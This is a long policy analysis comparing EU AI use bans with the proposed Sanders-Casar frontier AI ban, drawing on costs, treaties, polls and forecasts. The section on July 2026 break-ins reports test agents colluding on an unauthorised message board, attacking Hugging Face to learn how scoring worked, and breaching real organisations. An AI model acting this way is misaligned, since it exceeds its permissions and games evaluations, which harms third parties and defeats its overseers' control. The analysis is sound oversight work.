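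The scraping ban fits less well, since some police forces valued Clearview's searches but got no exception. They could still search their own photo databases, though, so they kept the basic tool. Legislators may also have narrowed the definitions for better reasons than lobbying. Credit scoring helps lenders judge who can repay, and banning it outright would hurt borrowers too. Five cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, but none of the five bans forced a large industry to give up its main business.

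Bans on AI uses give legislators limited evidence for judging companies' warnings about a frontier ban. Few companies depended on emotion recognition, for example, so few predicted that banning it would ruin them. If companies had predicted ruin and then prospered, legislators could discount similar warnings about a frontier ban.

### What a pause at 10^25 operations would reach

How much money and military power a frontier ban would sacrifice depends on where its threshold is set. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to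 train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The threshold is therefore about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute and a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the testing bill S. 2938, uses a threshold of 10^26, ten times higher than the ban's. This milder measure would apply to fewer models than the ban, covering Grok 4 but not GPT-4.

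Converting each threshold into a rough dollar cost shows how many developers it could affect. At half speed, an H100 chip performs about 5 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10^25 operations take 2 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 5.6 million chip-hours. The table assumes that a developer rents each chip for two dollars an hour.

| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the Sanders-Casar threshold | 10^25 | 5.6 million | $11 million |
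| Equal to GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 12 million | $23 million |
| At the threshold in S. 2938 | 10^26 | 56 million | $110 million |
| Equal to Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 280 million | $560 million |

These sums leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, and GPT-4 cost more at the time because OpenAI trained it on older chips. Still, a company that can spend $11 million on computing could cross the Sanders-Casar threshold. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold. The pause would therefore affect companies beyond the handful at the frontier, including some small enough to attract sympathy.

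Casar has tried to reassure users that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," as reported in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. According to Tom's Guide, the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. However, the pause would also forbid anyone to modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, so companies could sell their current models but could not retrain them to correct faults or add knowledge. They could still improve the software around a model, for example by connecting it to a better search engine. A model that could not be retrained would lose value each year, especially if foreign competitors kept improving theirs.

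Most of the computing power that companies have bought would stay in use during the pause, since running existing models also takes chips. The pause would hurt research more than serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to serving customers. Most of the research money went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of released ones. Many of those experiments were probably below 10^25 operations and would stay legal, but a developer has much less reason to run them if it is banned from training the large model they are meant to improve.

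The licensing system that follows the pause would also impose costs. Scripps News reports that a company could build advanced AI only under a federal charter, and that regulators could inspect its premises and systems and question its employees. Banks and drug makers already bear similar costs.

### A ban on superintelligence alone

A bill could drop the pause and prohibit only superintelligence. Developers could then keep training larger models until one came close to the prohibited level. Customers would keep the products they already use, and developers would keep their current sales. But developers would lose the profit they expected from superintelligence, which may be worth more than those sales.

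OpenAI's valuation gives a rough idea of how much investors could lose from a ban on superintelligence. The company is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, about 20 times its reported $70 billion in annual revenue. If investors would pay only five times revenue, or $350 billion, for the same company with no prospect of growth, then the remaining $1.05 trillion, three-quarters of the valuation, depends on expected growth. A ban on superintelligence would remove only part of that, because OpenAI could still find new customers for models below the limit. The size of that part depends on whether investors expect superintelligence, and how soon. For those who think it is decades away, a ban would remove little, while for those who expect it within five years, it might remove most of the company's future value.

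The ban's wording matters for the same reason. The lower threshold in Sanders and Casar's first summary would have threatened products close to those on sale, while the final definition delays the loss.

Politicians often find it easier to ban a technology that does not exist yet, because no one has bought it or works in a factory that makes it. Shareholders and governments still stand to lose from such a ban, because they already plan around the technology. Some employees are willing to accept the loss. The Los Angeles Times reports that current staff at leading AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill.

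Measures that would sacrifice less money and military power have attracted a wider range of sponsors. Scripps News describes two bills from 2026, each with one Democratic and one Republican lead sponsor in the House. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. The Sanders-Casar ban comes from an independent and a Democrat, both progressives. The larger sacrifice may explain the ban's narrower support, but Republicans may also avoid it because Sanders wrote it.

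### The ozone and climate treaties

International environmental agreements are a common test of whether high costs defeat a ban. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared two in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and governments later strengthened it into a full phase-out. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions but didn't ban any technology. The United States ratified the Montreal Protocol but refused to ratify Kyoto. Sunstein attributes this largely to each agreement's costs and benefits for the United States itself, as estimated at the time.

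| Policy | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with other countries taking part | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same CFC limits, by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

The Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency and mostly reflect the value of preventing skin cancer deaths. On these estimates, the protocol returned about 170 dollars for each dollar spent, and Kyoto returned about four cents. The Kyoto figure depends heavily on how an economist values distant or catastrophic damage, but American politicians were also pessimistic about the cost. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that would seriously harm the economy or impose no limits on developing countries.

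DuPont, then the largest maker of CFCs, helped lead the industry's resistance to limits until 1986, when it endorsed an international agreement. CFCs brought in about 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell substitutes at higher prices. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that its support for a ban served its commercial interests. An international agreement also bound its foreign competitors.

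Frontier developers are in a much worse position than DuPont was. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on their models, and neither has an obvious substitute for more capable ones. Google and Microsoft are closer to DuPont because they have other profitable businesses, so the first company to support a ban might be one of them. A ban on superintelligence alone would make developers' position slightly more like DuPont's, because they could keep selling weaker models as a partial substitute.

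Sunstein's comparison also shows that a ban's cost has to be weighed against its expected benefit. Suppose a frontier ban cost the United States $5 trillion. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the death of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. The ban would then be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points. Someone who thinks it would reduce the chance by a full percentage point would put the benefits at nearly seven times the cost. Someone who sees no danger would consider the ban a worse bargain than Kyoto, even if they agreed about how large the loss would be.

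The middle row of the table shows a harder problem. CFC limits were worth the cost to the United States even if no other country adopted them. As Koonin argues, limits on AI development lack this advantage.

### Weapons bans and the German nuclear phase-out

An industry's position on a ban can change when its financial interests change, as happened with chemical weapons. American chemical companies and the army's Chemical Warfare Service campaigned against the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war, and the Senate did not approve it until 1974. But by the 1990s, the main industry association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans making and storing the weapons. The companies no longer expected to profit from poison gas, and they feared losing about $600 million a year in exports to the treaty's trade restrictions if the United States stayed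 out. The Senate approved the convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, which protects the industry's main business. A company may make a toxic chemical for plastics or medicine, within limits and under inspection, but may not make it as a weapon. In this respect the convention is closer to Article 5 of the AI Act than to a frontier capability ban, which would forbid a model whatever its purpose.

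A 1995 protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently is another popular precedent, since states agreed to it before any army had used them widely. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent for a Ban on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that it was a special case because states gave up one narrow type of weapon for which they had alternatives. They kept lasers for aiming and measuring distance, even though these can blind someone by accident. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are a broad category with large military advantages, and some were already in use.

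Her argument applies with more force to frontier models, which are useful in nearly every branch of military work and have no close alternative. In the cases of autonomous weapons and human cloning, the money and military power at stake also predict a ban's success better than whether it targets a use or a capability. A ban on autonomous weapons would be a use ban, yet states had not agreed on one after more than ten years of talks in Geneva. Dozens of countries prohibit human cloning, which promised hardly any profit or military advantage, even though that ban stops scientists from developing a technology at all.

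Yet a ban can succeed even when a lot of money is at stake. Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, which supplied nearly a third of its electricity and earned large profits for its biggest utilities. A later government extended the plants' lives in 2010 but reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last reactors closed in 2023. The cost was bearable because the utilities had years to recover their investments and the state eventually agreed to pay four of them about 2.4 billion euros in compensation.

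A government could use the same methods for frontier AI, but compensation would be far harder. Compensating OpenAI alone for a tenth of the valuation it is seeking would cost $140 billion. Giving developers several years' notice would be cheaper, but they could race to finish the most capable models before the deadline. Germany also had other sources of electricity, and closing its reactors gave no rival state a military advantage. The German case shows that a government can impose a ban despite a large domestic industry, so rivalry between states is the harder part of the second difference to overcome.

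### American and Chinese statements since September 2026

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his government would "only encourage superintelligence" and not rein it in, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also said in the speech that American government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so he was probably talking about AI in general. That makes the remark weak evidence of a plan to build systems that surpass humans. But a president who refuses to restrain AI in general is unlikely to prohibit its most powerful form, so the remark is still good evidence that he opposes a ban.

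Three days later, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. On 26 September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

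Both governments give up very little by setting up an incident channel, because neither has to stop building anything. The channel may still help a later ban by giving officials practice in sharing information about dangerous systems. The two countries had already accepted one limit on military AI in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment restricts a use of AI in the most sensitive military field, but neither leader wanted to give that decision to a machine. Rival powers can evidently agree to limit military AI when they give up nothing they want, but a frontier ban would require both to give up systems they want.

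The Sanders-Casar bill tries to address this by calling for international agreements to stop superintelligence from being developed elsewhere, which Tom's Guide says may be one of the bill's biggest challenges. If China accepted a similar limit, each side would lose much less military power because neither would fall behind the other, but the commercial cost would remain.

### Better measures of the stakes

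Audited accounts would replace the weakest figures in this comparison. If OpenAI or Anthropic sells shares to the public, its prospectus will have to report revenue and describe its main business risks. It should then be easier to estimate how much the company spends on training new models, which a pause would stop, and how much on running existing ones.

Researchers could use share prices to estimate what investors think a ban would cost, but only if the ban had a real chance of passing. If a ban would halve Nvidia's value and a committee hearing raised the ban's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be 0.05% of the company's value, far too small to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. A vote that raised the chance by ten points would create an expected loss of 5%, which researchers could detect.

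Weakening the bill would give the most direct evidence of whether cost is why legislators oppose it. Sponsors could raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, or drop the pause and keep only the ban on superintelligence. If either change brought in many new supporters, cost had been keeping them away. If the same legislators still refused, they probably objected to the principle or did not believe in the danger.

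To learn whether a use ban can help bring about a capability ban that requires giving up money or military power, we would need a use ban that also required such sacrifices. The clearest example would be a binding ban on autonomous weapons, accepted by states that already deploy them. Its supporters would have overcome the same military rivalry that a frontier ban faces, which no prohibition in Article 5 required.

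## Documented harms and disputed future risks

The third difference is that use bans mostly respond to documented harm, while a frontier capability ban mostly responds to a forecast. However, the EU banned some practices that had hurt hardly anyone in Europe. The case for a capability ban also doesn't rest only on forecasts, because in 2026 AI systems being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

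### The Dutch benefits scandal and wrongful arrests

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to help choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often over small errors, and demanded that they repay years of benefits. Many families fell deep into debt. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, three months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

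Campaigners cite the scandal as a reason for the Act's prohibitions. *As of February 2025* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, mentions it alongside cases of people jailed because face-recognition systems mistook them for criminals. But software caused only part of the harm to Dutch parents. The authority was already treating parents this way before it had the model, and it read the law as requiring full repayment even after a minor mistake.

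Article 5 would also forbid only some versions of such a model. In its guidelines, the Commission says that a welfare agency engages in banned social scoring if, for example, it estimates fraud risk from irrelevant facts such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. An agency may still look for fraud using relevant, lawfully collected data.

The wrongful arrests fit the prohibitions even less well. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams because software had matched his driving-licence photo to a blurred image of a shoplifter. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and the city paid him $300,000 in 2024. By January 2025 The Washington Post had found at least eight Americans wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match. In these cases the police had searched for a face in a recorded image. Article 5 restricts the live scanning of crowds but, as AlgorithmWatch points out,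 doesn't ban searches of recorded images.

Live scanning also performed poorly, though with less serious consequences. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials by London's police and could confirm only eight of the system's 42 matches as correct. But the worst documented injuries came from a practice the Act leaves lawful. Known victims helped campaigners argue for bans but did not determine which practices legislators banned.

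### Social scoring and subliminal manipulation

When Europeans discussed social scoring, they usually had China in mind. Vincent Brussee of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, argued in *China's Social Credit Score* (2022) that China has no national score of the kind popularly described, in which the state uses AI to watch each citizen and adjusts a personal score that decides who may travel or borrow. The social credit system is mainly a collection of government records and blacklists. Much of it concerns whether companies obey regulations, and it uses little advanced technology.

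Some Chinese cities experimented with scoring residents. Rongcheng gave each resident 1,000 points to start with, deducted points for offences such as bad driving and added them for volunteering. The heavier penalties came from a blacklist of people who had not obeyed court judgments, usually by failing to pay a debt. According to the Associated Press, the authorities blocked people from buying air tickets 17.5 million times in 2018. People on the blacklist suffered, but they were there because of a court order rather than an algorithm's rating of their character.

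Even fewer cases supported the ban on manipulation. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) quotes one of the Commission's examples, in which a company plays an inaudible sound in its lorries to keep drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe, and uses AI to find the most effective frequency. Nobody had reported a company doing this. AlgorithmWatch's summary of the ban includes another of the Commission's examples, a talking toy that encourages a child to do dangerous things.

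European legislators had banned subliminal persuasion on weak evidence before. In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised popcorn sales at a cinema by flashing messages too briefly for the audience to notice. He later admitted that he had too little data to support the claim. In 1989 the European Community nevertheless prohibited subliminal techniques in television advertising. Hardly anyone objected, because advertisers were not relying on them.

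The EU's legislators have prohibited uses of AI because of what they might do, which supports the argument that bans on uses could ease bans on frontier capabilities. A politician who voted to ban social scoring cannot consistently say that a ban must wait for victims. But the precedent is limited. These bans required so little sacrifice that we can't tell from the votes how much legislators would give up to prevent a harm that has not happened. There was also little dispute that people would suffer if a government rated their character or a company secretly manipulated them, whereas experts on superintelligence disagree about whether anyone can build it and whether it would escape control.

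### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computers. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

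At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) reports that by October the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, had recorded more than 260 cases in 2026 of AI causing or nearly causing harm. But the catalogue covers harms of every kind, so the total is little evidence of dangerous capabilities.

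The break-ins came from frontier development itself, so they weaken the claim that it has no victims. No employer or police force had used the agents for a forbidden purpose, and the AI Act exempts testing before a system reaches the market. A use ban with the same limits would not have covered the break-ins.

The attack attributed to OpenAI's agents was still far from the loss of control that the Sanders-Casar bill is meant to prevent, which would require a system that people could no longer stop. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, but it took until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, to conclude that they were probably responsible. The agents had exceeded their instructions and cooperated without permission, but apparently to complete the task they had been given. Better isolation and faster monitoring might have prevented the attack without limiting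 what the models could do.

People can draw different conclusions from the same incident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a senator sees a 5% chance that developers will one day lose control of an AI system. If she thinks break-ins like these are three times as likely if that will happen as if it won't, then by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, her estimate should rise to about 14%. A colleague who also starts at 5% but thinks any carelessly designed test would produce such break-ins, whether or not developers will later lose control, should stay at 5%. More details about the attack won't bring their estimates closer unless those details bear on how likely it would have been in a world where developers keep control.

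### What forecasters and researchers expect

Experts are just as divided. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, regularly surveys a panel of AI specialists and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence, which it defined strictly as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

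Those answers concern when very capable AI will arrive. The institute's older work on whether it will be dangerous found much wider disagreement. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a later project in which the institute brought small groups of sceptics and worried experts together for weeks of discussion. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. Both exercises predate the models of 2026, so the participants might answer differently now.

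A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers suggests a much shorter timescale. It discusses an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress keeps accelerating. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, the researchers report that some tentative extrapolations show AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

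The paper and the panel could both be right, because a system could automate AI research long before it outperformed good lawyers and accountants at everything they do. But if AI research did speed up that much in 2028, it would be surprising if AI took until 2050 to outperform people in the other professions. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

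Legislators often respond to expert disagreement by waiting for better evidence. That works for emotion recognition, since a government that bans it a few years late can compensate people harmed in the meantime. For superintelligence, evidence that convinces everyone might not arrive until the catastrophe does. Even a low estimate can imply a large danger. The superforecasters' 0.38%, multiplied by the 8 billion people now alive, comes to about 30 million expected deaths. Few politicians reason this way, however, because a small probability is easier to ignore than a family that has lost its home.

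### Polls on a pause and a ban

American voters are more worried than the superforecasters. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 33% that it would cause human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. "High risk" has no fixed meaning, and some respondents may have used it for a small chance of something terrible. Still, the order of the answers suggests that the public worries most about harms that have already begun.

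Many Americans would nevertheless accept a pause. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a CNBC survey in which 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules for it. A year earlier, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67% in favour of a similar pause. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), published a week after Sanders announced the bill, reports about the same level of support for it. Other pollsters asked about the speed of AI development, and their results appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which covers a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

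| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 30 July to 4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulation is stronger | 67% for, 16% against, 17% unsure |
| Poll reported by Common Dreams, September 2026 | Voters | The Sanders-Casar bill | 68% for |
| YouGov for CBS News, 16 to 18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |
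| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | Adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| CNBC, before the November 2026 elections | Registered voters | Whether companies should pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules | 52% for a pause, 32% for continuing |

Verasight and CNBC asked different questions, so the fall from 67% to 52% doesn't mean that support for a pause has dropped. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed the pause, which may have made it sound more reasonable, and described systems more advanced than those most people use. CNBC surveyed registered voters, and its question about Congress may have brought out distrust of politicians.

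The results are also weak evidence of public views on a permanent prohibition. In the CNBC and Verasight questions, the pause ends once there are rules, so a supporter might be happy for companies to build superintelligence under those rules. People who liked only the bill's pause, or only its permanent ban, may still have supported the whole bill. The CBS News result is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, since developers could keep working on weaker systems, but it would be a poor basis for a long halt to all frontier training.

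These polls partly contradict Koonin's claim that public anger is about AI uses, not frontier AI. According to CBS News, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, about as many as wanted it to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

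But Koonin is right that many Americans want their country to lead. Most respondents to the CBS News poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. They wanted the country to slow down and also to stay ahead, and a ban might force them to choose between the two.

Koonin's expectation that people will defend AI's medical benefits also has some support. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports that medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which more Americans expected AI to help than to harm. When Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause and a superintelligence ban the day after the midterm elections, one man replied that he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider because AI research might save him (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial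 superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*).

### How much the issue counts at elections

A majority in a poll may do little for a ban if those people vote on other issues. In the NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about six in ten did. But Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of voters in the AP poll called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, while about nine in ten called the cost of living "crucial" or "major". The two shares are not directly comparable, because the second includes a weaker answer, but the cost of living clearly mattered to far more people.

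Other surveys also find less concern about AI than about household costs. In a poll of 5,062 adults a month before the election, Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 74% for petrol and energy prices and 73% for the prices of food and consumer goods. Slightly fewer, 48%, were very concerned about people being unable to find work.

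AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance in March, according to *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which Blue Rose Research prepared for the climate coalition America Is All In. The ranking method made people choose between issues, so they could not call everything important. AI was nevertheless rising in importance faster than any other issue the firm tracked, and this was before the summer's break-ins.

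The quarter of voters who call AI crucial are enough to matter to a legislator, especially in a close race. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear opposing voters more than they feared the industry's campaign money. But voters who call AI crucial might be thinking of jobs, children's safety or electricity bills. A legislator could satisfy many of them with a law on chatbots or layoffs without taking a position on superintelligence.

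### Votes against data centres

Voters had a more direct say on data centres. Forty-three cities voted in November 2026 to restrict data centre development, according to NDTV Profit. Local governments had already acted without such votes. The research service Heatmap Pro counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned construction, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). New York's Democratic governor ordered a one-year pause on new facilities, and Texas's Republican governor froze several projects pending an audit.

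The voters' stated reasons are mostly about where they live, so supporters of a frontier ban may be wrong to take these votes as a sign that Americans are ready to limit AI's growth. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution survey of 1,000 likely Georgia voters, carried out between 7 and 15 October, 61% opposed more data centres. Opponents' main concerns were the environment, the quality of life nearby, and water and electricity use. Help Net Security's *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports similar concerns nationally. Between January and the summer, the share of Americans who thought data centres mostly harmed the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% to 49%, and the share who blamed them for higher home energy costs rose from 38% to half.

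Two surveys distinguish more carefully between opposition to data centres and opposition to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months of 2026, while the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country stayed at 39%. If fear of AI had driven the increase, the second figure should have risen too. Change Research (2026) tested two versions of a question about building data centres nationally, one of which mentioned AI. Support for construction was 35% when the question mentioned AI and only slightly higher when it did not.

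CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. In its exit poll, people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help were more open to one. But people who dislike AI may differ in other ways, such as how much they worry about the environment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that frequent users of AI were far less negative about it than people who never used it, yet just as opposed to a local data centre. Adults under 30 were the most opposed, so age may explain part of this if frequent users tend to be young.

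These votes therefore mostly support Koonin, who counted energy use among the things that make people angry about AI. They also concern a grievance that governments can address without limiting what AI can do. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, introduced a bill to make data-centre operators pay for the extra electricity and water they need. The White House asked technology companies and utilities to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge", according to Tom's Hardware. Residents have less reason to support a frontier ban if their bills stop rising or the data centre moves to another county, though those who object to AI itself would be harder to satisfy.

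### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Even if people worry about both present harms and future catastrophe, campaigns about one might draw attention away from the other. Critics have often accused groups that warn about extinction of distracting the public from discrimination and surveillance. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this accusation in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

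Researchers ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans before collecting the data so that they could not choose their hypotheses afterwards. Participants were randomly assigned to read news headlines that warned of AI catastrophe, described present harms such as bias, or emphasised AI's benefits. They then rated their concern about various AI risks.

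Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence that raising one concern doesn't lower the other, at least within one sitting. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more worried about present harms than about existential risks.

The experiments are less informative about legislation. Participants could express as much concern as they liked about every risk, whereas parliamentary committees have limited time and campaigns have limited money. None of the headlines reported that a government had just banned an AI use, so the experiments did not test whether such a ban would make people feel that the problem was solved. The results do give campaigners some reason to think they can talk about extinction without losing supporters who joined because of wrongful arrests.

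### Surveys and tests that would narrow the dispute

A better survey would ask voters to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates whose positions on a superintelligence ban, data centres, energy prices and competition with China vary at random. Their choices would show how much support a candidate gains or loses by backing the ban, which no poll in the table measures. If any gain disappeared when the candidate also accepted falling behind China, Koonin would be right that the public's worry about control cannot sustain a frontier ban.

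Developers' next tests may clarify the risk. If the break-ins happened because staff set up the tests badly, they should become rare once companies isolate their agents properly. If more capable models keep escaping from better-isolated tests, careless staff will be a less likely explanation. Independent investigators would need to see the failed escapes as well as the successful ones, and to report whether any agent tried to avoid being shut down or to copy itself elsewhere. An agent that did either would be much closer to what the bill's sponsors fear than the agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored.

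It will also be possible to check the extrapolation to mid-2028. If AI systems are completing months-long research projects by then, legislators will have a reason to take the other predictions of rapid progress more seriously, though this would not prove that the systems are dangerous. If the systems are not completing such projects, sceptics will be able to say that a forecast used to justify urgency was wrong.

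## Whether passing one ban changes the odds of the next

A use ban could help a frontier capability ban in at least five ways. It could produce legal wording to copy, a regulator with staff and powers, a coalition with experienced legislators, a public that accepts that governments can ban AI, and companies that have adjusted to limits. The three differences between the bans affect these forms of help unequally, so a difference that prevents one may not prevent another.

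### Five channels for carry-over

Lawyers drafting a frontier ban could copy penalties, inspection rules and appeal procedures from a use ban, however rich the new ban's opponents were. The definition of the offence is harder to copy. Most prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act describe something done to a person, such as manipulation that causes significant harm, while a frontier ban has to describe a dangerous system before it has hurt anyone. The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would help, but it comes from the Act's duties on models, not its use bans. Drafters also couldn't reuse the Act's military exemption.

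A government that already has AI inspectors can give them new tasks. California created its Air Resources Board in 1967 to fight smog, and in 2006 the legislature put the same agency in charge of cutting greenhouse gases. The agency took on the new work even though much of the harm from climate change was still a forecast, whereas smog had already been making people ill. Military stakes are a bigger obstacle for AI, because armed forces may turn inspectors away and no national regulator can enter a rival country's laboratories.

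Coalitions carry over less well from one ban to the next. The politicians who negotiated Article 5 in 2023 won partly by exempting the police, which gave them little practice at beating opponents whom a frontier ban cannot exempt. Victims' groups may leave once the practice they opposed is illegal, and groups that value AI in medicine may change sides. Individual legislators do keep their experience, and several who wrote state AI laws won seats in Congress in 2026, although those laws were not bans.

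Voters who have seen a government ban one AI practice without ill effects may find a second ban less strange. This effect depends on what voters think the first ban was for, but not on who opposes the second, at least until those opponents start advertising. If voters accept bans only when they can picture a victim, banning face scanning at work will not prepare them to ban superintelligence. Their acceptance of a ban that had no ill effects also doesn't show whether they would tolerate an expensive one.

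Finally, companies often fight a limit, then build it into their products and stop complaining. This acceptance does not carry over from use bans to a ban on superintelligence, because the stakes are higher. A developer can add a filter to an image generator and keep selling it, but a ban on superintelligence would stop the developer from building it at all. The difference in opponents is an obstacle only when the use ban binds small vendors alone, since the large developers then have no limit to get used to. Whether the harm is documented or forecast makes little difference, because companies have to comply either way.

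| Channel | Stronger opponents | More money and military power at stake | Forecast harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal wording | Intact | Weakened, because the military exemption is unusable | Broken for definitions, intact for penalties and procedures |
| Regulators' staff and powers | Mostly intact, though opponents can seek budget cuts | Weakened by military secrecy and foreign laboratories | Mostly intact, though staff must learn to test systems before any harm occurs |
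| Coalitions and experienced legislators | Broken for coalitions that won by exempting strong opponents | Weakened, because some allies would lose from a frontier ban | Weakened, because victims' groups may leave |
| Public acceptance | Intact unless opponents campaign publicly | Weakened, because the first ban cost voters nothing | Broken if voters want to see victims first |
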